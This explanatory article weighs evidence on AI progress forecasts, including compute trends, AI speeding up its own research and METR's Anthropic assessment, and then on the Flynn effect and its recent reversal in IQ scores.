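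These figures roughly reproduce the recent trend. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, the combined effect is like a 13.5-fold increase in compute each year. A tenfold increase in compute goes with about 15 more points on the ECI, so a 13.5-fold increase should add about 17. The actual rise has been 14 to 16 points a year.

If training compute stopped growing, threefold algorithmic progress alone would add about 7 points a year by the same arithmetic, less than half the present rate. The slowdown could be worse, because researchers need compute to discover better algorithms. According to one estimate, OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Many algorithmic improvements also work best in very large models, so they would help less if models stopped getting larger.

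The supply of chips may limit AI progress. Worldwide AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, more slowly than the computing power used in training runs has grown. Developers can close the gap for several years by devoting a larger share of their chips to final training runs, but this leaves fewer for experiments and customers.

Money is another limit. If a training run cost $1 billion and the price tripled every year, a run would cost $243 billion after five years. Revenue has kept up so far. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that investors still fund most of these companies' spending, so that spending depends on investors' expectations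 as well as sales.

Data centres also need land, electricity and local consent. Local opposition helped stop at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and developers have cancelled $85 billion worth in three years. Researchers disagree about whether training data will run short. Some argue that better algorithms get more out of the same data. Others think that much of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from better data, and that some of those gains, such as those from filtering out poor text, can happen only once.

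Companies can also choose to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026 over safety concerns. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that several leading laboratories supported a call from Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump opposed it. If governments or companies enforced a long pause, most of the forecasts below would be too early.

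METR looked for such limits in a review of Anthropic's internal data that ended in October 2026. It saw no sign of shortages in algorithms, computing or data that would halt progress within 12 months. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR changed its mind about these limits several times during the review and has little confidence in its conclusion.

### Could the returns fall?

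Each tenfold increase in computing adds about 15 points to the ECI, so each additional point requires more computing than the last. Progress looks steady only because inputs have grown exponentially. Cunningham and colleagues found no sign that the gain from each tenfold increase is shrinking, but their evidence comes mostly from models released before 2025.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that AI's gains will shrink. Many recent gains came from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and from letting models reason for longer before they answer. Both need a great deal of extra computing for each improvement. Companies could quickly increase this computing while it was a small part of their budget, but they cannot keep doing so once it takes up most of the budget. This is a good reason to doubt that the trend can continue for a decade. The argument is harder to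 test over one or two years, because companies publish little about how they divide their computing.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, makes the stronger claim that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence at any size, because learning to predict text does not give them an adequate model of the physical world or the ability to plan in it. Household robots perform poorly, which fits his view. The rapid gains on ARC-AGI's unfamiliar games count against extending his view to planning in general, since those games require planning, though they are much simpler than the physical world.

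Many researchers share some of LeCun's doubt. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers, 52.4% of whom thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough. Only 3.9% thought it was impossible. The poll is small, so it is weak evidence of what the field believes. Even if AGI needs a breakthrough, it may not take long, particularly if AI can help find it.

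### The feedback argument

AI may speed up its own development, because more capable models help researchers find better algorithms, which produce still more capable models. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, which would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues show that this doesn't follow automatically, even if AI can do all the research. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and experiments still need chips. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute. Their condition is

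return to research × research gain per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. A unit of efficiency is a 2.7-fold improvement, which adds about 6.5 points to the ECI. Each round of improvement can therefore produce another at least as large if each point of capability makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

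The best available estimate in September 2026 was a productivity gain of about 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers had said in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. The company's leading model was then 16 points above the one it had offered in early 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI, and a 9% gain compounded over 16 points is roughly fourfold. A 15% gain per point would have made the engineers about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising, so the loop could become self-sustaining soon.

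AI companies report that AI is doing a growing share of their work. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though it used its own models to rate this. It also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months.

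None of these figures measures how much faster research is going. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher gets at most twice as much done. Staff surveys don't measure research speed reliably either. METR criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In later informal polls, Anthropic employees put their productivity gain at about 12-fold, which METR also treated as very weak evidence.

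### Is Anthropic's progress speeding up?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers more direct evidence. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the rate of improvement rose 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

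METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a much lower figure of 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later increase.

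Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other companies go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

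Anthropic had been more cautious in August, when it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic's statement and METR's later estimate therefore differ less than the headlines suggest.

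The technology writer Ramez Naam sees no intelligence explosion in the public data. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of Anthropic's public models could show a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview rather than a lasting change of pace. That interpretation is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are included, so the case for a continuing acceleration depends heavily on models the public can't test.

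METR's estimate also doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues, several of whom work with METR. AI can double the rate of progress while companies keep adding staff and chips, without being able to keep it accelerating if those inputs stop growing. By November 2026, there was reasonably good evidence that AI was speeding up AI research at one leading company, but no good evidence that the process could sustain itself.

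### What each forecaster was asked

Forecasts of when AI will match or surpass people range from 2027 to the next century. The longest-running surveys come from AI Impacts, which asks AI researchers about two milestones. The first is when unaided AI can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is when machines could do the same for every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the results of its 2023 survey.

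*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) covers a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains the newer and much earlier dates that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in November. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave his forecast in October, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (The Free Press Journal, 2026).

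| Source | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | Unaided machines outperform people at every possible task | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | Machines could take over every occupation | 50% chance by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
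| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The wording of a question alone can shift forecasts by decades. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to take over every occupation. Yet respondents to AI Impacts' survey put these two milestones 69 years apart, so at least one of the dates can't be taken at face value. A newer edition of the survey moved the date for machines outperforming people at every task to 2042.

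Definitions affect forecasts in a more sensible way on the forecasting site Metaculus. One question there is about a "weakly general" system that can pass a conversation test, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. Another requires harder tests and a robot that can assemble a model car. Forecasters expect the second system several years after the first, which makes sense if robotics lags behind other AI abilities.

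The Forecasting Research Institute's forecast of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Including the 20% chance that it arrives later or never would move the overall median to the late 2050s. The forecast is also for when most panel members will agree that AGI exists, which could be later than when it first does.

This panel and the AI Futures Project, however, both describe AI that can do almost all white-collar work better than skilled professionals, so definitions don't explain why their forecasts differ. Lifland and colleagues give such AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the panel's answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039. Some of that gap may exist because the panel answered in April and May, before METR's report. But most of it looks like real disagreement about whether AI will keep speeding up its own research or run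 into obstacles. Gizmodo quotes an expert in a similar survey who expects bottlenecks in areas AI hasn't yet mastered to slow its impact.

The AI Futures Project calls METR's report the biggest single reason for its new dates. It also extended several trends separately. Extending self-reported productivity gains gave mid-2028 for an AI that could replace all human researchers, and extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does gave late 2027. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because both methods use Anthropic's data and the company's staff or models supplied the ratings. The project based its update on a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3-fold, in which case AI would account for much less acceleration than the update assumes.

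### How earlier forecasts have fared

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast AI's test results would improve. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos.

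The experts also gave AI a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. Getting there from the Mythos result would take about 1.4 doublings, or around six months at the pace since 2023 and nine at the slower pace since 2019. Either pace would put the date in late 2026 or early 2027. Many of the experts probably underestimated how quickly exponential growth adds up, though they may instead have expected a sharp slowdown.

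Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. He had also underestimated it himself. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Eighteen months is a short test, and progress was unusually fast during that period.

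The AI Futures Project's forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Its members wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027, and later moved their dates back. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its founders, had moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that the group now infers from METR's report. An error that large is a reason to distrust the model behind the forecast, including its new dates.

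Hassabis has also changed his forecast repeatedly. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away. Ten months later he said two to three years. In April he had listed continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems, so his newer forecast assumes that researchers will solve them quickly.

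Forecasters who underestimated benchmark scores have not necessarily overestimated the time left until AI passes people broadly, because a system can exceed every forecast on software tasks and still be unable to learn on the job. These underestimates are a good reason to expect faster progress on measurable tasks than the Forecasting Research Institute's panel does, but a weaker reason to expect AI to surpass people sooner at everything else.

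Some of the boldest forecasts will also be hard to check. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that the report doesn't define AGI, so nobody can say what would count as a miss. Benaich scores his own forecasts, and judged two of the previous year's ten correct, five partly correct and three wrong. The AI Futures Project defines its milestone for 2027, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had reached it, because they would need to know how well the company's AI systems did research without human colleagues.

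## Did human intelligence rise during the twentieth century?

Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three IQ points a decade for most of the twentieth century, although forecasts of when AI will surpass people usually treat human ability as fixed. A gain of three points a decade adds up to 30 points, or two standard deviations, in a century. A person with an average score at the start of the century would score about 70 on the norms in use at its end, below roughly 98% of people. The rise in scores is well established, but psychologists still disagree about what caused it and how much of it was a rise in intelligence.

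### Two editions of the same test

James Flynn, a political scientist at the University of Otago in New Zealand, came across the rise by accident. In 1981, he was comparing the scores of black and white Americans on military tests, and looked in the manuals of standard IQ tests to see whether the two kinds of test agreed. The manuals didn't cover this, Flynn recalls in *Searching for Justice* (1999), but each described people who had taken both the new edition of a test and the previous one, and these people always scored higher on the old edition. For example, children who averaged 100 on a Wechsler children's test with 1972 norms averaged 108 on the edition with 1947–48 norms.

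The same children took both tests, so a difference in ability can't explain the eight-point gap. The 1972 norm group had performed better than the 1940s group, which made an average score harder to reach on the newer edition.

Old norms can change decisions about individuals. Suppose a test's norms are 20 years old and scores have risen by three points a decade since. A child who would score 68 on current norms scores 74 on the old ones, and so doesn't qualify for a diagnosis of intellectual disability if it requires a score of 70 or below. About 2.3% of people score below 70 on current norms but only 0.8% do on the old ones, so the old norms would identify about a third as many people. *To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) notes that IQ cut-offs also affect who is eligible for the death penalty.

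Flynn then looked for every study in which the same people had taken two or more Wechsler or Stanford-Binet tests. His 1984 paper used 73 studies with 7,500 participants aged 2 to 48. It showed that white Americans had gained 14 IQ points between 1932 and 1978, or about three a decade.

Arthur Jensen, a psychologist and prominent defender of *g*, doubted that this was a real rise in intelligence. He noted that the samples might be biased, that the questions had changed between editions, and that children might be reaching their adult level earlier without ending up any higher. He suggested looking at mass military testing with unchanged questions, particularly Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people work out the missing piece of an abstract pattern. Jensen considered Raven's an especially pure measure of *g* and expected no gains on it, and Flynn expected very small ones.

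In November 1984, Flynn received data from the Netherlands that he calls a "bombshell" in *Solving the IQ Puzzle*. His 1987 paper covered 14 countries. The best Raven's data came from military tests of almost everyone in successive year groups of young adults in the Netherlands, Belgium, Israel and Norway. Scores in the first three countries rose by 18 to 20 points in a generation. Norway's scores rose at a similar rate until 1968, then slowed to 7.5 points a generation. These results overcame Jensen's objections about sampling, changed questions and early maturity. The gains on Raven's were larger than on any other kind of test in the survey.

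### Larger gains in reasoning than in knowledge

*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples from 31 countries, with almost 4 million people. Between 1909 and 2013, scores on full IQ tests rose by an average of 2.8 points a decade. Fluid ability, or reasoning on unfamiliar problems, rose by 4.1 points a decade, and crystallised ability, which includes vocabulary and general knowledge, rose by 2.1. In a different set of 285 studies, 14,031 people took two tests with different norms, and the average gain since 1951 was 2.3 points a decade.

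The rise was uneven. Scores on full tests rose by 0.8 points a decade in the early years, then by 7.2 points a decade from the 1920s to the mid-1930s. The rate fell to 2.1 until 1947, recovered to 3.0 until 1976 and has averaged 2.3 since. Gains in crystallised ability had almost stopped by the late 1980s, and some countries have reported falling scores since the 1990s.

Flynn's figures give a more detailed picture of which tests improved.

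| Test | Typical gain in a 30-year generation |
|---|---|
| Similarities (a Wechsler subtest) | About 20 points |
| Raven's Progressive Matrices | About 18 points |
| Full Wechsler and Stanford-Binet tests | 9 to 18 points |
| Purely verbal tests | About 9 points |
| Wechsler arithmetic, general knowledge and vocabulary | Little or none, though vocabulary rose in German-speaking countries |
| School achievement tests | Little or none |

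Scores rose less the closer a test was to what schools teach. This counts against the view that people simply became cleverer, because cleverer pupils should also learn more at school.

### What might have caused the gains?

*It Runs in the Family* (Wänström, O'Keefe and colleagues, 2023) lists more than a dozen plausible explanations for the Flynn effect, but finds weaknesses in all of them and no consensus among researchers.

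Schooling is an obvious possible cause of the rise because people spent more years in education as the century went on. Pietschnig and Voracek found larger gains among adults than among children, which fits this explanation because adults have had time to benefit from the extra years. Scores also rose more where income per person grew faster, perhaps because richer countries could afford better schools. But some studies have found gains in children too young for school, and schooling doesn't easily explain why fluid ability rose more than knowledge. Schools may have taught general problem-solving instead of facts. Flynn replies that this would amount to teaching *g*, and that it would still be unclear why pupils with more *g* did no better in their school subjects.

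Better nutrition explains the larger gains in fluid ability more easily, because malnutrition seems to harm fluid ability more than crystallised ability. People also grew taller over the same period. The psychologist Richard Lynn credited nutrition with at least 15 points of the gain over fifty years. If he is right, the worst-fed people should have gained most, which would narrow the spread of scores. Researchers have found this in Austria, Denmark, Norway, Spain and the United States, but not in every study. But nutrition has most of its effect early in life, so it can't explain why adults gained more than children.

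The same difficulty applies to better health. Fighting an infection takes energy that a young child's brain needs to develop, and the brain uses up to 87% of a newborn's energy. Countries with more infectious disease have lower average scores, but they also tend to be poorer and have worse schools. Removing lead from petrol and paint may have added four or five points in the United States since the 1970s, but it can't explain the earlier gains, which happened while exposure to lead was increasing.

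The evidence that smaller families raised scores is weak. According to one calculation for Iowa, they could have added 1.4 points a decade, perhaps because parents had more time for each child. But Pietschnig and Voracek found larger gains where birth rates were higher, the opposite of what this theory predicts. Their birth-rate data began only in 1960, and a national birth rate is a crude measure of family size. Wänström and colleagues cite Scandinavian studies that found the Flynn effect between siblings, which differences between families can't explain. In American data, though, most of the effect was between families.

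Genetic change was too slow to explain much of the rise. Some researchers have suggested that people increasingly had children with partners from outside their own community, which reduced the harm done by inbreeding. Even under ideal conditions, this would have added only about three IQ points in 50 years.

Familiarity with tests probably accounts for some of the gain. People have become more willing to guess when they don't know an answer. Someone who guesses on 16 eight-option questions instead of leaving them blank would gain two marks on average. But the gains are still substantial in studies that correct for guessing. Scores were also rising before fast multiple-choice tests became common, and guessing helps little on many tests of knowledge.

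Flynn later attributed more of the rise to habits of abstract classification. In the Similarities subtest, people have to say what two things have in common. In his 2007 book *What Is Intelligence?*, Flynn imagined putting such a question about dogs and rabbits to an American in 1900. The person might say that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, but the answer that earns full marks is that both are mammals. Modern schools and jobs reward this kind of classification, which would explain why scores on Similarities and Raven's rose so much while those on arithmetic and vocabulary barely moved. This is the best explanation for the pattern across tests, but it is hard to check because nobody measured these habits in 1900.

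Television and computer games are a less convincing explanation for these habits. Similarities is a verbal test, and scores on Raven's were rising quickly before most people had a television. Scores in rural Kenya, where people had little access to such technology, rose by about 1.8 points a year between 1984 and 1998.

In 2001, Dickens and Flynn proposed that several small causes could have produced a large rise if they reinforced one another through "social multipliers". In their theory, slightly better reasoning leads people to more demanding work and conversation, which improves their reasoning further and raises the standard for those around them. For example, suppose each point gained led to another 0.8 points. An initial gain of one point would then eventually grow to 1/(1 − 0.8), or five points. Pietschnig and Voracek knew of no direct test of the theory.

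They favour a broader explanation of the overall trend, in which safer and healthier conditions lead people to have fewer children, later in life, and leave more energy for mental development. This explanation combines better food, less disease, smaller families and more schooling, any of which could produce gains without the others. It is therefore compatible with almost any pattern of gains, so its good fit with the data is weak evidence for it.

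### The trouble with taking the gains literally

Flynn thought the gains were too large to reflect a rise in intelligence. Dutch scores on Raven's Progressive Matrices rose by 20 IQ points between 1952 and 1982, so the average man of 1952 would score 80 on the 1982 norms, and about 37% of the 1952 men would score below 75. Jensen had written that a person with an IQ of 75 or less might be a keen baseball fan but not know how many players are on a team. Flynn asked whether almost 40% of Dutch men in 1952 could have been incapable of understanding football.

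The British figures are even harder to accept. On the norms for people born in 1967, about 90% of those born in 1877 would have an IQ below 75. The 90% figure is too high because the older group took the test at 65, by which age performance on Raven's has declined, and because the British samples were not as good as the military ones. Flynn's more cautious estimate was still 70%.

Flynn also imagined a Dutch teacher with an IQ of 110 on the 1952 norms. She would have been brighter than 75% of her senior pupils that year, level with the average pupil in 1967 and behind 75% of pupils in 1982. He doubted that any Dutch teacher had noticed such a change. Teachers' impressions are poor evidence, because experience helps a teacher stay ahead of a class, but a change that large should have been hard to overlook.

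Pietschnig and Voracek mention some signs beyond test scores that intelligence really rose, such as younger top chess players and growing numbers of patents and scientific articles. These trends have other likely causes, including better training and more people working in science.

Flynn concluded that IQ tests can't compare the intelligence of generations with very different cultures. By 1994 he thought people had become better at certain kinds of abstract problem-solving, but not more intelligent as such. His examples show that a score of 75 couldn't have meant the same thing in 1952 as it does today. A person who scores 75 now probably also has a small vocabulary and difficulty with everyday arithmetic, whereas many Dutch men in 1952 may have had trouble only with unfamiliar abstract puzzles.

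### Did the tests keep measuring the same thing?

Psychologists can check part of this statistically. A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same ability in the same way in both generations, so that people of equal ability can expect equal scores whenever they were born. A simple model of one subtest is

score = intercept + loading × ability + error

The loading is how much the score rises per unit of ability, and the intercept is the part of the score that doesn't depend on ability. If average ability is 10 in both generations, the loading is 2 and the intercept is 5, both generations average 2 × 10 + 5 = 25. If the younger generation has learned a trick for that kind of question, its intercept might be 8 and its average 28, although its ability is no higher. Researchers therefore check whether a single set of loadings and intercepts fits both generations about as well as separate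 sets do.

In 2004, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues applied this kind of check to five sets of test data and found that invariance did not hold, meaning that changes in the underlying abilities could not fully explain the gains on individual subtests. Researchers therefore can't treat the whole gain in scores as a gain in ability, though ability may still have risen.

The same problem can produce a false decline. In 2015 researchers reported that French scores on the Wechsler adult test had fallen between 1999 and 2009. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) describes a reanalysis that traced the fall to questions that worked differently for the 1999 and 2009 groups.

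### Were the gains in *g*?

If the whole rise were due to *g*, scores should have risen most on the subtests that depend most on *g*, those with the highest *g*-loadings. If *g* rose by 0.5 standard deviations, scores should rise by 0.4 standard deviations on a subtest with a loading of 0.8 and by 0.2 on one with a loading of 0.4.

Giangrande and colleagues tested whether a rise in general ability, or *g*, could alone explain the gains in test scores. They used results from 1,187 American twins on three editions of the Wechsler children's test, taken between 1957 and 1999. The twins' general ability rose by an estimated 3.1 points per decade of birth, but eight of the eleven subtests did not change as a rise in *g* alone would predict. For example, scores for arranging pictures into a story rose more than expected, and vocabulary scores rose less. Most of these differences were small to moderate.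 The estimated rise in general ability is uncertain because the statistical model fitted the data poorly. It scored about 0.62 on a standard index of fit, and researchers usually look for at least 0.95.

Pietschnig and Voracek also concluded that the gains were not in *g*, but their argument depends on which tests measure *g* best. They classed tests of crystallised ability as the most dependent on *g* and tests of fluid ability as the least, so they took larger fluid gains as evidence against a rise in *g*. Jensen used Raven's, a fluid test, as a benchmark for *g*. By his standard, the same results would suggest that *g* rose a great deal. Psychologists therefore can't tell from the size of the gains whether *g* rose until they agree on how to measure it.

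### The Austrian studies

Andrzejewski and colleagues looked instead at whether the correlations between tests weakened as scores rose. They compared 1,392 Austrian residents who took the same six subtests in about 2005, 2011 or 2018. Over the whole period, scores rose on every subtest, by 0.21 to 0.91 standard deviations, or about 3 to 14 IQ points. The subtests passed the check for measurement invariance, but the check left out the 2005 group because the researchers lacked its answers to individual questions.

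Their measure of how strongly a single general factor tied the subtests together fell from 0.908 in 2005 to 0.892 in 2018. This drop could be due to chance, and the 2005 group was not representative of the population in age and sex. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier Austrian study that found clearer evidence of weakening. Scores rose on all its subtests over as much as 19 years, while the general factor weakened by up to 7%, more than chance would easily explain.

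Oberleiter and colleagues suggest that people are specialising, like a decathlete who concentrates on the javelin. The athlete's total score improves at first, but results in one event predict results in the others less well. Modern work may have a similar effect on mental abilities by rewarding people for being very good at a few things.

However, Oberleiter and colleagues found no such weakening among 204 Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers tested between 1992 and 2016, although scores on most subtests rose. This is a weak test of the idea because the sample was small and everyone in it had passed a demanding selection process, which leaves less variation between people and makes correlations harder to measure.

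Even a clear weakening of the correlations between subtests would not show that average *g* had fallen or stayed the same. If everyone gained five points on every subtest, the correlations would not change, because they depend on how people compare with others of their own generation. Correlations can also weaken because people's scores become more alike, as they would if the lowest scorers had gained most.

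Some researchers call the gains "hollow" because they aren't proportional to the tests' *g*-loadings. Giangrande and colleagues reply that *g* is a statistical summary, not intelligence itself. Iodine deficiency and brain injuries don't affect mental abilities in proportion to their *g*-loadings either, but nobody dismisses that damage as hollow. This is a good reason to treat the improvement in abstract reasoning as a real change in what people could do. But vocabulary, arithmetic and school results improved much less, so the whole rise of two standard deviations shouldn't be treated as a rise in general intelligence.

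## Has the rise in IQ scores stopped or reversed?

Average IQ scores have fallen in several rich countries since the 1990s, a change psychologists call the reverse Flynn effect. The declines vary in size and in the skills affected, and scores are still rising elsewhere. The longest records come from the Nordic countries, whose armed forces have tested most young men for decades, often with questions that barely changed.

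### Norwegian conscripts

*Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) analysed the military test scores of about 730,000 Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991. According to Reason's *People Are Getting Dumber*, the average score rose from 99.5 for men born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell almost all the way back, to 99.7, for those born in 1991.

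These averages understate the fall. Towards the end of the period more men had no score, and men without scores tended to have low-scoring brothers, so they would probably have scored low themselves. Leaving them out raised the average. After adjusting for this, Bratsberg and Rogeberg estimated that scores fell by about 3.3 points per decade of birth after 1975, roughly as fast as they rose for most of the twentieth century.

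### The comparison of brothers

A country's average can fall because people from the same kinds of family score lower than they used to, or because low-scoring families make up a growing share of the population. Brothers help to separate the two explanations because they have the same parents. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, explain how they used this:

1. They measured the trend across families by averaging the scores of first-born sons in each birth year.
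2. They measured the trend within families by comparing brothers born in different years. Later-born sons usually score a little lower than first-borns, so they allowed for birth order.
3. They repeated the comparison using only families whose first two children were boys. This time they also allowed for missing scores, for changes over time in the birth-order gap, and for the tendency of a very high scorer's brother to score closer to the average.
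4. They checked whether the two trends matched.

Suppose a second son normally scores 2 points below a first-born brother five years older. The gap should shrink to 1 point if scores are rising by 0.2 points a year, and grow to about 3.7 points if they are falling by 0.33. A change in the mix of families alone would leave the gap at 2 points. In the Norwegian data, the gap narrowed among men born before 1975 and widened among those born later.

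The two trends were almost identical. Scores rose by 0.20 points a year within families and 0.18 across them, then fell by 0.33 a year within families and 0.34 across them. This close match depends on the adjustments in the third step. The simpler comparison showed a much smaller fall within families than across them, though it also showed a rise, a turning point around 1975 and a decline.

This is strong evidence against family size as the cause. Two brothers have the same number of siblings, so a change in family size can't explain why the younger one falls further behind. Immigrants' own scores can't have lowered the average either, because the analysis included only men born in Norway to two Norwegian-born parents. Immigration could still have affected these men indirectly, for example through crowded schools. Bratsberg and Rogeberg also don't rule out changes in education, media use,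 nutrition and health, which can affect brothers differently if they grow up a few years apart.

By contrast, *What Causes the Anti-Flynn Effect?*, a 2018 synthesis of results from several countries, found that high immigration predicted larger falls in scores, in a statistical model that accounted for 37% of the differences between results. But countries with high immigration may differ from others in many ways, and the Norwegian study's design removes most such differences. Immigration might change the average score in some countries, but Norway's scores fell even without that effect.

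### How large is the genetic effect?

Some researchers blame the falls on "dysgenic fertility", in which people with lower ability have more children and pass on genes that lower the next generation's scores. The comparison of brothers counts against this too, because younger brothers don't inherit systematically worse genes than older ones. Bratsberg and Rogeberg also found that low-scoring Norwegian men had fewer children than higher-scoring men.

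Genetic selection seems to be happening, but slowly. Kong and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, studied 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. They gave each person a polygenic score, which adds up many genetic variants that are slightly more common among people who stay longer in education. The average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations a decade. Because the score captures only some of the relevant genes, the researchers thought the full genetic decline could be two to three times faster.

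Even at three times the rate, the genetic decline would have little effect on IQ. If a fall of one standard deviation in these genes lowered IQ by 15 points, which is certainly too much, a fall of 0.03 standard deviations a decade would lower it by 0.45 points. Norwegian scores fell about seven times as fast. The Icelandic decline also continued through decades when test scores in many countries were rising, so it can't explain why scores in Norway suddenly changed direction.

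### Danish conscripts

Denmark's record is longer. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* (Hegelund, Teasdale and colleagues, 2021) covers 1,556,770 men born between 1940 and 2000. The army's test has used the same 78 questions on logical, verbal, numerical and spatial reasoning since 1957. With the average for men born in 1940 set at 100, scores rose to an estimated 108.9 for those born in 1980. The rise had been slowing for decades, from 3.8 points among men born in the 1940s to 0.3 among those born in the 1970s. Scores then fell by an estimated 0.6 points among men born in the 1980s and 1.3 among those born in the 1990s.

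The 1980 peak is less certain than it appears, because Hegelund and colleagues had complete scores only for men born up to 1958 or from 1987 onwards and fitted a smooth curve to fill the gap. The later scores do not follow that curve closely. They dropped by 0.4 points between the 1990 and 1991 birth years, then by a full point for the next birth year, coinciding with the army's switch from a paper test to a computer version. After that they stayed level. Much of the estimated fall in the 1990s cohorts could therefore come from the new format.

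A change in who took the test could have hidden a larger fall. The share of men the army excused before testing, usually for health problems, rose from 13% of those born in 1987 to around 20% of the youngest. Excused men tended to have disadvantages associated with lower test scores. If all young men averaged 100 and the excused men averaged 90, excusing 13% would leave a tested average of 101.5, and excusing 20% would raise it to 102.5, enough to cancel a real fall of one point. The Danish figures are therefore good evidence that the long rise ended, but weak evidence for the size of any decline since.

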